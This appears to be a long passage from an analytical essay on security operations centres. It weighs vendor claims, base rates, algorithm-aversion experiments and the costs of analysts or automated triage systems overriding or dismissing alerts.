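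The value of an independent test depends on how many bad products fail it. If 30% of products are good, the test in the table would fail 62% of all products. Real tests often fail far fewer. All 20 products in AV-Test's 2022 results scored at least 5.5 out of 6, so the scores barely help a buyer choose between them. In September 2026, according to PR Newswire's *Toughest Test Yet* (2026), 11 of 14 products passed a test by another company, AV-Comparatives. If 30% of the 14 were good, passing would raise a product's chance of being good only to 38%, even if every good product passed. Most of the 14 may in fact be good, which would make 30% too low a starting point, but the pass rate alone can't show whether they are.

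A harder test is of limited use to a buyer if the results are anonymous. The four vendors in *Beyond the Hype* supplied their products only on that condition, and the Navy's competition had a similar rule. A buyer can use such results to revise her opinion of the whole market, including the 30% she starts with, but not to choose a product.

MITRE's results do name the products, but Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that many practitioners struggle to interpret them, partly because MITRE doesn't say which outcomes are better. A vendor can then offer its own simple interpretation. A buyer with an hour to study the results would do better to ignore the detection rate and compare how many alerts each product raised and how much harmless activity it flagged.

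### After the product is installed

Marketing is meant to influence purchases, but an analyst usually starts using a product after someone else has bought it. Her own SOC's records soon become much better evidence than the vendor's claims. The last row of the table assumes that alerts are independent and that 20% of a good product's alerts are real, compared with 2% of a bad one's. Three real attacks among the first 20 alerts would then raise the chance that the product is good from 30% to 93%, a larger increase than the independent test produced.

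Once a SOC has several months of records, the vendor's advertising hardly matters, because the SOC can estimate precision itself. Suppose a vendor promised 95% precision, but the SOC has investigated 200 alerts and found 60 real attacks, a precision of about 30%, give or take six points. The vendor's promise was badly wrong, and the analyst may reasonably expect little of its next product. But if she responds by treating each alert as only 10% likely to be real, she is discounting the 30% for the vendor's exaggeration, even though that figure came from the SOC's own investigations.

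Disappointment with a vendor's claims can easily lead analysts to trust a product's alerts less than they should. If 60 of a product's 200 alerts are real attacks, its precision is 30%. That would impress most SOCs if the vendor had promised 20%, but disappoint them if it had promised far more. Analysts should trust an alert equally in both cases, because the product's precision is the same.

Some vendors' figures are more informative than others. CrowdStrike reported 13.3% precision when it compared its model with its older rules, and a company trying to impress careless buyers would be unlikely to choose that number. Even though it comes from the seller, such a figure deserves more weight than "100%" because it includes a baseline and customers can check it against their own alerts.

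Local records are much less informative about missed attacks, so the analyst needs outside evidence. Experiments like the Navy's are a good reason to be skeptical of any product said to catch nearly everything. She can also have colleagues run a few dozen known attack techniques on her own network and count how many set off an alert. If the product catches half of them, it makes sense to keep the other detectors running and take the product's alerts as seriously as before.

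## The evidence that people reject useful algorithms

Analysts who doubt a detector because attacks are rare or because its vendor exaggerates are responding to facts about the detector. They may also doubt it simply because it is an algorithm. In experiments, people have turned down an algorithm's help shortly after watching it outperform them, which neither base rates nor drift can explain.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) builds on decades of research in which algorithms usually made better forecasts than people. One review it cites combined 136 studies of human health and behavior and found that algorithms did about 10% better on average. This suggests that someone who always prefers human judgment will often end up with the worse forecast, but the review didn't cover security, so it doesn't show that detectors beat analysts.

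### Betting against a better forecaster

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies. In the first, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer for an MBA program. They read a few facts from real students' applications, such as test scores and work experience, and guessed each student's later percentile rank among classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model that used the same facts, and they told the participants so.

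One group made practice forecasts for 15 students and saw the right answer after each. A second group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, a third saw the model's forecasts alongside their own, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for a paid round of ten. They made their own forecasts either way, and earned $1 for each counted forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

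The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on the model than people who hadn't. The same happened when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, even though their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also happened when they had to choose between the model and a stranger, so pride in one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation.

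Across the five studies, Dietvorst and colleagues showed 741 people how both the model and a human had performed. This group was among the least likely to choose the model, although 610 of them had seen it outperform the human. The other 131 had some reason to avoid it, since they had seen a short run of forecasts that misled them about which was better. But even the 610 chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform. That difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

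Some loss of confidence was justified. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but its actual performance was equivalent to six. People who had seen the model's forecasts expected about 15, which was still too high but much closer.

Participants were biased in how they compared the model with people. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. In the MBA study, participants who saw both sets of errors were about equally confident in the model and the human, although their own practice errors had been 15% larger than the model's. Most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human.

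A security analyst is in a similar position to the people who watched the model, because she sees a detector's false alarms every day. But the participants made one all-or-nothing choice for ten forecasts, which is more like deciding whether to switch off a detector than deciding how to handle one alert. Unlike an analyst, they also couldn't investigate before deciding.

### The effect of slight control

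In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a math test. They told participants that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and that the model had no information beyond what participants would see. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, only 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it.

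The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a later study with online participants, 47% chose a model they couldn't change, 71% chose one they could adjust by 10 percentiles, and 68% chose one they could adjust by only two. A two-percentile adjustment can barely improve a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, so someone who cared only about accuracy would have almost no reason to let that option affect their choice. This is good evidence that something besides accuracy influenced the participants.

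The study is weaker evidence that the 53% who refused the unchangeable model were biased against algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants the model's average error, 17.5 percentiles, but not their own. Some of those who refused may have thought they could do better, which would be overconfidence rather than a dislike of algorithms.

People who could make limited adjustments also forecast more accurately, mainly because more of them used the model. More freedom didn't always help. In the airline task, 77% chose the model when they could replace 10 of its 20 forecasts, but their errors were about as large as those of people who couldn't change anything. If the same holds in a SOC, analysts might be more willing to use a detector's ratings if they could move an alert's severity up or down one level, but letting them discard half of its verdicts might lose the gain in accuracy.

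### Evidence that people accept algorithms

Other experiments have found the opposite preference. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make estimates about an image and to forecast romantic attraction and the popularity of songs. Participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

This is consistent with the 2015 studies, which were mostly about what happens after people see an algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues complain in a footnote that others have cited an influential paper on that effect, evidently *Algorithm Aversion*, as if it showed how often people use algorithms in general. They also report that the preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate rather than another person's advice, and among people who make forecasts professionally. Both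 conditions are common in a SOC, where an experienced analyst often weighs a detector's verdict against her own judgment. It is therefore risky to assume that analysts share the general public's preference for algorithms.

Some apparent aversion to algorithms disappears when people know how well the human and the algorithm perform. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalyzed a study that had concluded patients always prefer a human. They found that patients preferred the human only when the two had performed equally well in the past, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had done better.

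Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, argue that some earlier experiments favored the human by telling participants more about the human than about the algorithm. They ran three experiments with 841 participants and gave equal information about the human and the algorithm. In the first, people imagined investing a tenth of their income and chose between an expert and an algorithm, with different profits and different amounts of control over the decision. The average choice was 3.75 on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), not significantly different from the midpoint of 4. Profit and control both influenced choices across the experiments. The investments were imaginary, though, so nobody lost money by choosing badly.

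Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, did pay participants for accuracy. In this preregistered experiment, 349 people in the UK judged whether each of five answers to economics questions was correct, earning £0.50 for each correct judgment. All three groups saw the same answers, but one was told that economists had written them, another that AI chatbots had, and the third was told nothing about the source.

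Antoniou found no significant difference between the human and AI labels. On questions that called for more judgment, participants accepted about 3 percentage points more of the answers labeled as human. But with a sample this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points in favor of the AI label to 9 points in favor of the human label. Antoniou calculates that the experiment had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large bias but not against a modest one.

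The task also differed from the one in the 2015 studies. Antoniou's participants could read each answer and judge it on its merits, and they got no feedback on whether the source had been right. An analyst reading the evidence attached to a new detector's alert is in a similar position. People may accept a machine's answer when they can check it and still refuse to let the machine decide for them.

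### An experiment with threat intelligence

Most of these experiments have nothing to do with security. An exception is *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 master's students in computer science, about half of whom reported some security experience. The students had three hours of lectures on threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) and on assessing vulnerabilities. A day later, each read eight shortened reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre about real software flaws.

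Each report came with a recommendation to rate the likelihood of an attack as medium or high. The supposed source was either "A. Milliband", a senior analyst with over 15 years of experience, or "HackHunter", an established machine-learning algorithm with high accuracy scores. Each student received four recommendations from each source, two that matched the center's own rating and two that the researchers had reversed to make them wrong.

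Students disagreed more often with advice attributed to the algorithm than with advice attributed to the human. The odds of disagreement were about 1.9 times as high (95% confidence interval about 1.3 to 2.8). For instance, if students had rejected 40% of the human's recommendations, they would have rejected about 56% of the algorithm's. Experience with machine learning made no significant difference, but students with security experience disagreed less with both sources.

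The students didn't reject wrong advice significantly more often than right advice. Perhaps they were slightly better than chance at spotting wrong advice and the experiment was too small to show it. Either way, their extra disagreement with the algorithm probably did little harm here. When half of the recommendations are wrong and there are only two possible ratings, the advice is no better than a coin toss, so rejecting it more often doesn't reduce accuracy on average. The same habit would cause many more errors with a source that was usually right.

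Van Gerwen and colleagues also asked how biased each recommendation seemed. Disagreeing with a recommendation raised its perceived bias by 0.58 points on a five-point scale. The label changed it by only 0.005 points, and the two sources were statistically equivalent in a separate test. So an analyst who complains that a model is biased may mean only that she disagreed with it. Asking the students only whether a model seemed biased would have missed the aversion that showed up in their decisions.

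There are two reasons not to rely heavily on this result. The two sources had different kinds of credentials, 15 years of experience and "high accuracy scores", and a student could reasonably have given the first more weight. The students also received course credit whether or not their ratings were accurate.

The recommendations themselves may also have affected the results. In the published design for the first of two student groups, the human always recommends "medium" and the algorithm always recommends "high". Students who thought "high" was excessive would then have looked averse to algorithms. The paper also defines codes for the opposite pairing, so the second group may have received it. That would partly cancel the problem.

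Van Gerwen and colleagues call their experiment preliminary and ask for replications with professionals. They also cite an experiment by Whyte that included military professionals, who showed algorithm aversion in a cyber-conflict scenario unless they believed humans were involved in the analysis, even though the information was the same in both cases. Together, the two experiments make it plausible that some people in security discount a machine's advice because of its source, but they don't show how common this is among working analysts.

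### Students who may have relied too much on a model

People in security can also rely too much on algorithms. *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) tested two groups of master's students on security tasks, including spotting phishing emails, ranking passwords and responding to suspicious logins. One group of 11 worked without help, and the other group of 10 could use any language model they liked.

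The students with language models did better on most of the easy and medium tasks. The largest gap in the phishing task was on a legitimate message, which 88% of the aided students identified as harmless, compared with 18% of the unaided students.

On one hard question, however, several students in the aided group missed the correct defense, which was to share threat intelligence. In another hard task, they often matched redundancy (keeping spare systems) with threats that it does little to stop. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that fluent, confident answers led students to trust the models too much.

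That explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. No language model was tested alone, so a wrong answer could be the model's mistake or the student's own. The samples were also tiny. Some students in the aided group didn't use a model even when it would probably have helped, and they tended to give vaguer answers on those tasks. Some students in that group may therefore have relied on the models too much and others too little.

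A SOC that responds to skepticism by telling all its analysts to trust the model more might help those who dismiss good alerts, but it would make things worse for those who copy the model's conclusions into reports unchecked.

### When discounting an algorithm is rational

A person who gives an algorithm less weight than its average accuracy seems to deserve may be using information that the algorithm doesn't have, rather than being biased. Suppose a detector with 24% precision flags an employee's login from Brazil, and the analyst knows that the employee is at a conference there. If that situation is 50 times more common among harmless flagged logins than among malicious ones, the probability of an attack falls from 24% to about 0.6%. The analyst is right to doubt this alert far more than she would based on the detector's precision alone. But 0.6% is still 12 times the 0.05% threshold from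 the earlier example, so a quick message to the employee is worthwhile.

Dietvorst and colleagues largely ruled out this explanation by giving the model and the participants the same facts. Participants could also have used general knowledge, such as which states have very busy airports, but the model still outperformed them by a wide margin.

Average accuracy also doesn't reflect how harmful each error is. Suppose that in 1,000 events, a detector's only mistakes are five missed attacks, while an analyst's only mistakes are 50 false alarms. If one missed attack is as bad as 500 false alarms, as Ulvila and Gaffney assumed, the detector's mistakes are as bad as 2,500 false alarms, compared with the analyst's 50. It would be rational to prefer the analyst, even though the analyst makes ten times as many mistakes.

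An analyst's interests may differ from her employer's. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. If managers react this way, an analyst might protect her career by ignoring a useful model. That could be rational for her even though it is bad for the organization, and telling her about algorithm aversion wouldn't change her incentives.

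Finally, past accuracy may not carry over to new cases. In the MBA study, the practice students and the later ones came from the same pool, so the model's accuracy in practice was a fair guide to its accuracy when money was at stake. Drift makes a detector's record a less reliable guide. But an analyst who discounts the detector for this reason should ask whether her own experience has the same problem, since her sense of what an attack looks like may also be out of date if attackers have changed their methods.

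### What an experiment has to measure

An experiment can separate bias from justified discounting only if the researchers know how accurate each source is on the cases in question, what information each source had, and the consequences of each kind of mistake for the participants. They can then fairly test whether people would have done better by relying on the algorithm more.

It also helps to know why people relied on it too little, and a model in Antoniou's paper makes a useful distinction. In simplified notation, the gap between a person's evaluation of a human's work and of identical work by an algorithm is

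gap = *w*(*h* − *a*) + *d*

Here *h* and *a* are the person's beliefs about the average ability of humans and of algorithms, and *d* is how much more she dislikes using an algorithm than relying on a human. The weight *w* is *P*/(*P* + *E*), where *P* is the precision of her prior beliefs about quality (how certain she is of them) and *E* is the precision of the evidence she sees.

Suppose an analyst believes that human verdicts are 20 points better on some quality scale, and her dislike of algorithms adds another 5. If the evidence is as precise as her prior beliefs, the weight on those beliefs, *w*, is 1/2 and the gap is 15 points. If the evidence is nine times as precise, *w* is 1/10 and the gap is 7 points. Better evidence shrinks the part of the gap that comes from her beliefs but leaves the 5 points of dislike. A practical test is therefore to attach the full evidence to an alert and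 see whether analysts still reject the machine's verdict more often than an identical one from a colleague.

The part that comes from beliefs about accuracy is a bias only if those beliefs are wrong. If human verdicts really are 20 points better, the analyst should take this into account when the evidence is thin. An experiment therefore has to compare people's beliefs about each source's accuracy with its measured accuracy.

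| Study | Accuracy of both sources known | Paid for accuracy | Asked how accurate people thought each source was | Security task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Antoniou | Yes, identical answers | Yes | No, only about trust in algorithms | No |
| Van Gerwen and colleagues | Yes, equally often wrong | No | No, only about bias, quality and usability | Yes |
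| Pekaric and colleagues | No | Not stated | No | Yes |

The two sets of studies by Dietvorst and colleagues are the best evidence that people reject useful algorithms, because their results are the hardest to explain as rational behavior. Neither set involved security. The results of the two security studies are much easier to explain as rational, and neither study recorded whether someone who doubted an alert would have opened it anyway.

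A SOC could fill that gap by testing its analysts on old alerts whose outcomes it knows. It would tell them, at random, that each alert came from either a machine-learning model or a rule written by a colleague, and state the same 24% precision for both. The analysts would estimate the probability that each alert was real and say whether they would open it. If they typically gave 10% to the "model" alerts and 24% to the "rule" alerts, they would be biased against the model. Both estimates are far above a 0.05% threshold for opening an alert, so the bias would do little harm if analysts still opened them all. But an analyst who opened only the "rule" alerts would miss every attack among the "model" alerts.

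## What is gained and lost when analysts override a detection

An analyst who overrides a detection may be dismissing a false alarm or a real attack. Counting how often each happens isn't enough to judge the analyst, because dismissing one real attack can do as much harm as investigating thousands of false alarms.

### Counting overrides by cost

Suppose an analyst closes 500 alerts in a month without opening them, and 499 of them are false. She also investigates 100 events that the detector had cleared, and one is an attack. The table uses the earlier costs of $50 per investigation and $100,000 per missed attack.

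| Override | Right | Wrong | Investigation costs | Attack losses | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closes 500 alerts unopened | 499 | 1 | $25,000 less | $100,000 more | $75,000 worse |
| Investigates 100 events without alerts | 1 | 99 | $5,000 more | $100,000 less | $95,000 better |

An alert is worth opening if the chance that it is real exceeds 0.05%, so dismissing alerts unopened saves money only if the analyst is right more than 99.95% of the time. She is right in 99.8% of her dismissals, so they leave the SOC $75,000 worse off than if she had opened every alert. Her extra investigations save twenty times what they cost, even though she is wrong in 99% of them.

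*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) uses two measures that are easy to confuse. The negative predictive value is the share of dismissed alerts that are benign, and the false-negative rate is the share of attack alerts that are dismissed. Even an analyst with no skill can have a very high negative predictive value. At the Illinois supercomputing center, where about 0.0077% of alerts came from true attacks, an analyst who dismissed every alert would have had a negative predictive value of 99.99% and a false-negative rate of 100%.

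If the analyst investigates before she closes an alert, she spends the $50 whether or not she overrides the detector, so overriding saves only the cost of responding. If the response would be to disconnect the $20,000 server from the earlier example, she should override the detector whenever the probability of an attack is below 20% after her investigation.

### Real attacks that people dismissed

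Alahmadi and colleagues begin their paper with the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target. Months earlier, Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector made by FireEye. It flagged the attackers' malware, and Target's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that feature off.

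Target later said that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it didn't need immediate follow-up. If so, the team read the alarm but misjudged its priority. FireEye's product was known mainly for running suspicious files in a virtual machine and watching what they did, so the case is poor evidence about distrust of machine-learning models.

The 2021 breach of Ireland's health service involved more warnings. According to PwC's independent review for the service, antivirus software detected two common attack tools on the first infected computer on March 31 but didn't block them because it was set only to monitor. On May 13, the service's security provider warned of unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, going back to May 7. The security team asked for the servers to be restarted, and the attackers set off their ransomware the next day. By May 13, the evidence was much stronger than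 a single alert, so a low opinion of antivirus alerts in general couldn't have justified waiting. The review describes the detector as antivirus software, not as a machine-learning model.

The 3CX case comes closest to the usual idea of a mistaken override. On March 22, 2023, customers of 3CX, which makes business phone software, began reporting that SentinelOne's security software was flagging an update to 3CX's desktop app. Some asked on 3CX's forum whether this was a false positive, and support staff suggested asking SentinelOne. A week later, CrowdStrike reported malicious activity from the app, which attackers had tampered with before 3CX distributed it. SentinelOne described its alerts as behavioral detections and markets its behavioral engine as AI, so a learned model may have raised them, but the marketing isn't proof that one did.

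Suspecting a false positive was reasonable because the update came from a known supplier and had a valid signature. Analysts can check whether other antivirus products flag the same file, but the absence of flags is weak evidence that newly altered software is safe. Suppose 99% of harmless updates and 90% of newly tampered ones go unflagged by other products. The absence of flags then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, so it would lower a 10% probability of attack only to about 9%.

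These three cases show that *L*, the loss from ignoring a real attack, can be far more than $100,000. We can't use them to estimate how often dismissals are wrong. People remember them because they ended badly, and nobody publishes a review of the thousands of alerts that the same teams correctly dismissed. Reviewers also know which alert to look for, while the analysts had to pick it out of everything else in the queue.

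### Twelve analysts and six alarms

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested how accurately twelve full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking region judged real alarms from that SOC. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases and explain each decision. They had their usual tools and data but couldn't consult each other or use AI.

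The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83%), but correctly explained only 22 of those 60. In one case, a firewall rule for software developers had triggered the alarms. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one could explain why.

The 83% depends heavily on which cases were chosen. Two of the researchers picked six by hand to cover a range of causes and difficulty, and two of the six were real attacks. In a SOC where 99% of alerts are false, a much smaller share would be real attacks. The alarms also came from the SOC's standard rules, so the result measures how analysts judge rule-based alerts, not how they judge a model's detections.

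Analysts overrode the detector 45 times by calling an alarm false. They were right 41 times (91%) and dismissed a real attack the other four times. They had 24 chances to recognize an attack, of which they missed these four and gave no answer in one more.

If the same rates held in a SOC with 1,000 alerts, ten of them real, analysts would correctly dismiss about 850 false alerts and wrongly dismiss about two real ones. Their dismissals would be right 99.8% of the time, but they would miss about one attack in six. This is only an illustration, because 24 decisions about two attacks are far too few to give a reliable rate.

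Security software had already blocked both attacks. One analyst explained a decision with "action was prevented, it is OK". That reasoning makes sense for a blocked scan from outside, but one of the real alarms came from a computer inside the network trying to contact an attacker's server, and blocking the connection doesn't remove whatever was trying to make it.

One of the correct answers is also in doubt. Moosmann and colleagues classify a case involving Windows connectivity checks as a trivial false positive, but in a footnote they call it a true alarm because the machine should never have produced that traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts made 54 correct decisions, or 75%. An analyst with five minutes can hardly be certain about an alarm that researchers with access to the SOC's records have trouble labeling.

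Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or in the SOC's database of its machines. Analysts may have access to better information than the detector and still not find it in time, which weakens the common argument for overriding detectors because analysts know things the detector doesn't.

In an earlier exercise by Kersten and colleagues, which Moosmann and colleagues summarize, four analysts each judged ten alerts and together got 36 of 40 right. Three of the four errors were on alerts that deserved attention. Both exercises suggest that analysts are fairly good at judging alerts, but neither included enough real attacks to show whether analysts can safely dismiss alerts.

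### People who check a model's verdicts

People who can override a model often do worse than the model alone, even though they could match it by always accepting its answer. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when the person alone was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was better.

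A trial at Microsoft provides data to make the same comparison for security analysts. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 outside analysts judged emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's AI agent, a control group worked without it, and a third group got emails in the agent's order without knowing an agent was involved.

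The agent had made no errors on the original 93 emails, so Bono introduced errors by attaching a false verdict and a plausible justification to some emails. Each analyst judged five malicious and 20 harmless emails, and the agent was wrong about one of each. Bono told the group that saw the verdicts that "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" verdicts about 95% of the time. Analysts earned four points for recognizing a malicious email and one for recognizing a harmless one, and their pay depended partly on their scores.

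The following table applies those points to the rates at which analysts overrode the agent.

| Agent's verdict | Emails per analyst | Share overridden | Points gained or lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Malicious", correct | 4 | 12% | −1.9 |
| "Malicious", wrong | 1 | 46% | +0.5 |
| "Not malicious", correct | 19 | 14% | −2.7 |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 1 | 54% | +2.2 |

Each analyst overrode about four verdicts, and only about one of those overrides was right. Together, the overrides lowered each analyst's score by about two points. Accepting every verdict would have earned 35 of the 40 possible points, while analysts who saw the verdicts averaged about 33 and the control group about 29. As in Vaccaro and colleagues' review, people working with AI outperformed people alone but not the AI alone. The agent's score of 35 was determined by the number of errors Bono planted, but he chose that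 number to match Microsoft's internal measurements.

Whether these overrides are harmful also depends on which verdict the analyst rejects. If missing a malicious email is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, each analyst loses about 240 points by rejecting the agent's "malicious" verdicts and gains about 267 by rejecting its "not malicious" verdicts. With that weighting, a SOC would benefit from letting analysts mark additional emails as malicious but making it harder for them to clear emails the agent has flagged. The difference between 240 and 267 is too small to show whether overriding helps overall, since each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind.

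Bono, by contrast, argues that having people check the emails that Microsoft's product closes as harmless brings little protection, because the reviewers mostly agree with its agent anyway. Seeing the agent's verdict did make analysts worse at catching its misses. They failed to recognize 46% of the malicious emails it had cleared, compared with 17% in the control group.

But checking has a meaningful benefit. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, the team finds about 70%. If analysts also check the cleared emails and catch 54% of the agent's misses, the team finds about 81%. Bono's table gives the time per email in seconds, but its figures are consistent only if the unit is minutes. A harmless email then takes roughly 1.8 minutes to check, so checking 20 cleared emails would take about 37 minutes, which works out to a little over an hour for each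 additional malicious email found. At $50 an hour, that is worthwhile if missing a malicious email costs more than about $60. If the agent missed fewer malicious emails, each additional one would take longer to find.

The trial also shows why a SOC might accept some misses. With the agent's real accuracy on the 93 emails, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and Bono attributes 83% of this gain to the agent closing harmless ones. Analysts can spend the time they save on other alerts.

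Studies outside security have had mixed results on how well people spot a model's errors. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases caught most of the AI's mistakes, and its good advice helped more than its bad advice hurt. On 122 low-confidence questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one kind of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right but made no significant difference where it was wrong. People who saw the AI's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

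More human review can reduce the number of attacks a SOC catches, because each added reviewer who can dismiss alerts may dismiss a real attack. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates the effect using assumed figures, including that analysts recognize 90% of the attacks they review. When they go from reviewing a small share of alerts to reviewing all of them, the false alarms that lead to action fall from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also falls from 97.1% to 88.5%. If a missed attack is 500 times as bad as acting on a false alarm, full review is worthwhile only when fewer than about one event in 360 is an attack, even before counting the analysts' time.

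### The trial with 148 analysts

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, ran another trial of AI assistance in July and August 2025. It randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC work to investigate two simulated alerts either by hand or with a product from Dropzone AI. One alert concerned access to files stored with Amazon, and the other failed logins to Microsoft accounts.

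Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that participants with the product correctly decided whether the first alert needed further action 97% of the time, compared with 68% for those without it. On the second alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. Participants with the product were also 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second.

Other accounts of the trial give different figures. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) puts the unaided group's accuracy at 86% and 81%, which would make the benefit much smaller. The association's accuracy figures fit its headline claim of a 22–29% improvement, if that means percentage points, but its press release gives 22% for the first alert and 29% for the second, the reverse of what those figures imply.

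Dropzone had an interest in the result. The association's press release says the company supported the project but had no influence on its content. Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* says the company commissioned the study. Random assignment protects against some kinds of bias, but a sponsor can still back a trial on alerts that suit its product.

Even taken at face value, the trial is weak evidence about overrides. It compared people who had the product with people who didn't, so it can't distinguish those who checked a correct verdict from those who simply copied it. To find out whether human judgment added anything, the association would also have had to score the product alone and include cases where it was wrong, which is hard to do with only two alerts. The result does count against refusing to use such a tool at all, since participants who had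 it were more often right.

### Software that dismisses alerts

Companies increasingly let software decide which alerts reach an analyst. The software then makes the overrides, and the same accounting applies.

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at Sophos, which monitors its customers' networks. AACT learns from how analysts handled similar alerts over the past day, week and month. It predicts whether they would add a new alert to an investigation, and closes the alert if the probability is low enough. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%.

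We can estimate costs from that rate if we assume that analysts investigated about 13% of the 3.1 million alerts, as they did in the data Sophos used to develop the system. AACT would then have wrongly closed about 5,700 of the 1.9 million alerts it closed, so about 99.7% of its closures would have been right. Most alerts take Sophos analysts between one and 16 minutes, so $5 is a more realistic saving per closure than $50. At $5 each, the closures would have saved about $9.5 million, which is more than the wrong ones would have cost if their average cost was below about $1,700.

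A wrongly closed alert is much less serious than a missed attack. Some alerts that deserve investigation turn out to be harmless, and Turcotte and colleagues report that in all but two cases the underlying events also produced other alerts. So AACT's closures were probably worthwhile, even though their accuracy was below the 99.95% in the earlier example, where every mistake cost $100,000.

Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, tested a language-model system on past alerts from a large company's SOC. The system writes and revises its own triage instructions, and the researchers rejected any version that dismissed a threat in the 100 development alerts. On 150 later alerts of each of four types, it still caught every threat in three of the types. One of those three included only five threats, so catching them all was an easy test.

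For the fourth type, suspicious programs running on a computer, the software caught only 81% of threats. Based on the averages Chen and colleagues report, it dismissed about 80 of the 150 alerts, including about 12 threats. Its perfect record on past alerts did not hold a little later, which is a good reason to keep checking a sample of the alerts it closes.

An unrestricted language model can do much worse. In test runs described in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model reviewed 114 alerts from other detectors. It closed about 90% of the false ones, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that came with evidence of an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found disappeared from the queue entirely. An analyst would be right to object to letting this model close alerts, because it overrides too many correct detections.

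Some published figures cover the false alerts a system removes but not the real ones. *Carbon Filter* (2025) describes a triage system, used by thousands of customers, that reduces false alerts by more than 82%. A buyer can't tell from that figure alone whether the system is worth using, because that also depends on how many real alerts it removes.

False-negative figures can also mislead, depending on which alerts they include. Turcotte and colleagues compared AACT with an earlier system, DeepCase, on a public dataset. DeepCase leaves an alert unscored when it isn't confident, and about three quarters of the unscored alerts were attacks. DeepCase caught 93% of attack alerts if the unscored ones are excluded, but 67% if they count as missed. The 93% figure is fair only if people investigate the unscored alerts.

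### Why few SOCs know how good their overrides are

A SOC usually records what an analyst decided but seldom finds out whether the decision was right. At Sophos, alerts that analysts don't add to an investigation immediately get the label "benign". Chen and colleagues also used analysts' everyday decisions as labels, and they note that two analysts may treat the same alert differently for good reasons. A model that scores well on either set of labels has therefore learned to agree with analysts, and its measured false-negative rate leaves out any kind of attack that they routinely dismiss.

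Sophos does better than most by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed. This catches cases where AACT's decision differs from the analysts', but it won't catch errors that both make unless someone investigates the sampled alerts more thoroughly than usual.

Checking dismissed alerts thoroughly is expensive because so few of them are real attacks. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.05% of its dismissals are real attacks, a SOC would have to investigate about 6,000 randomly chosen dismissals and find no real attacks. At $50 per investigation, that costs $300,000. Most SOCs can't afford this, and without the feedback, analysts who wrongly distrust the detector can continue to do so.

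Staging attacks takes less work and also measures how often analysts dismiss real ones. If colleagues stage 60 attacks that set off alerts over a year, and analysts dismiss six of them, the analysts' false-negative rate is about 10%, and probably between 4% and 20%. The staged attacks have to resemble real ones, and analysts must not be able to tell that they are staged. This test doesn't measure how many real attacks are in the queue, so the SOC still has to estimate that number before it can estimate the losses from its dismissals.

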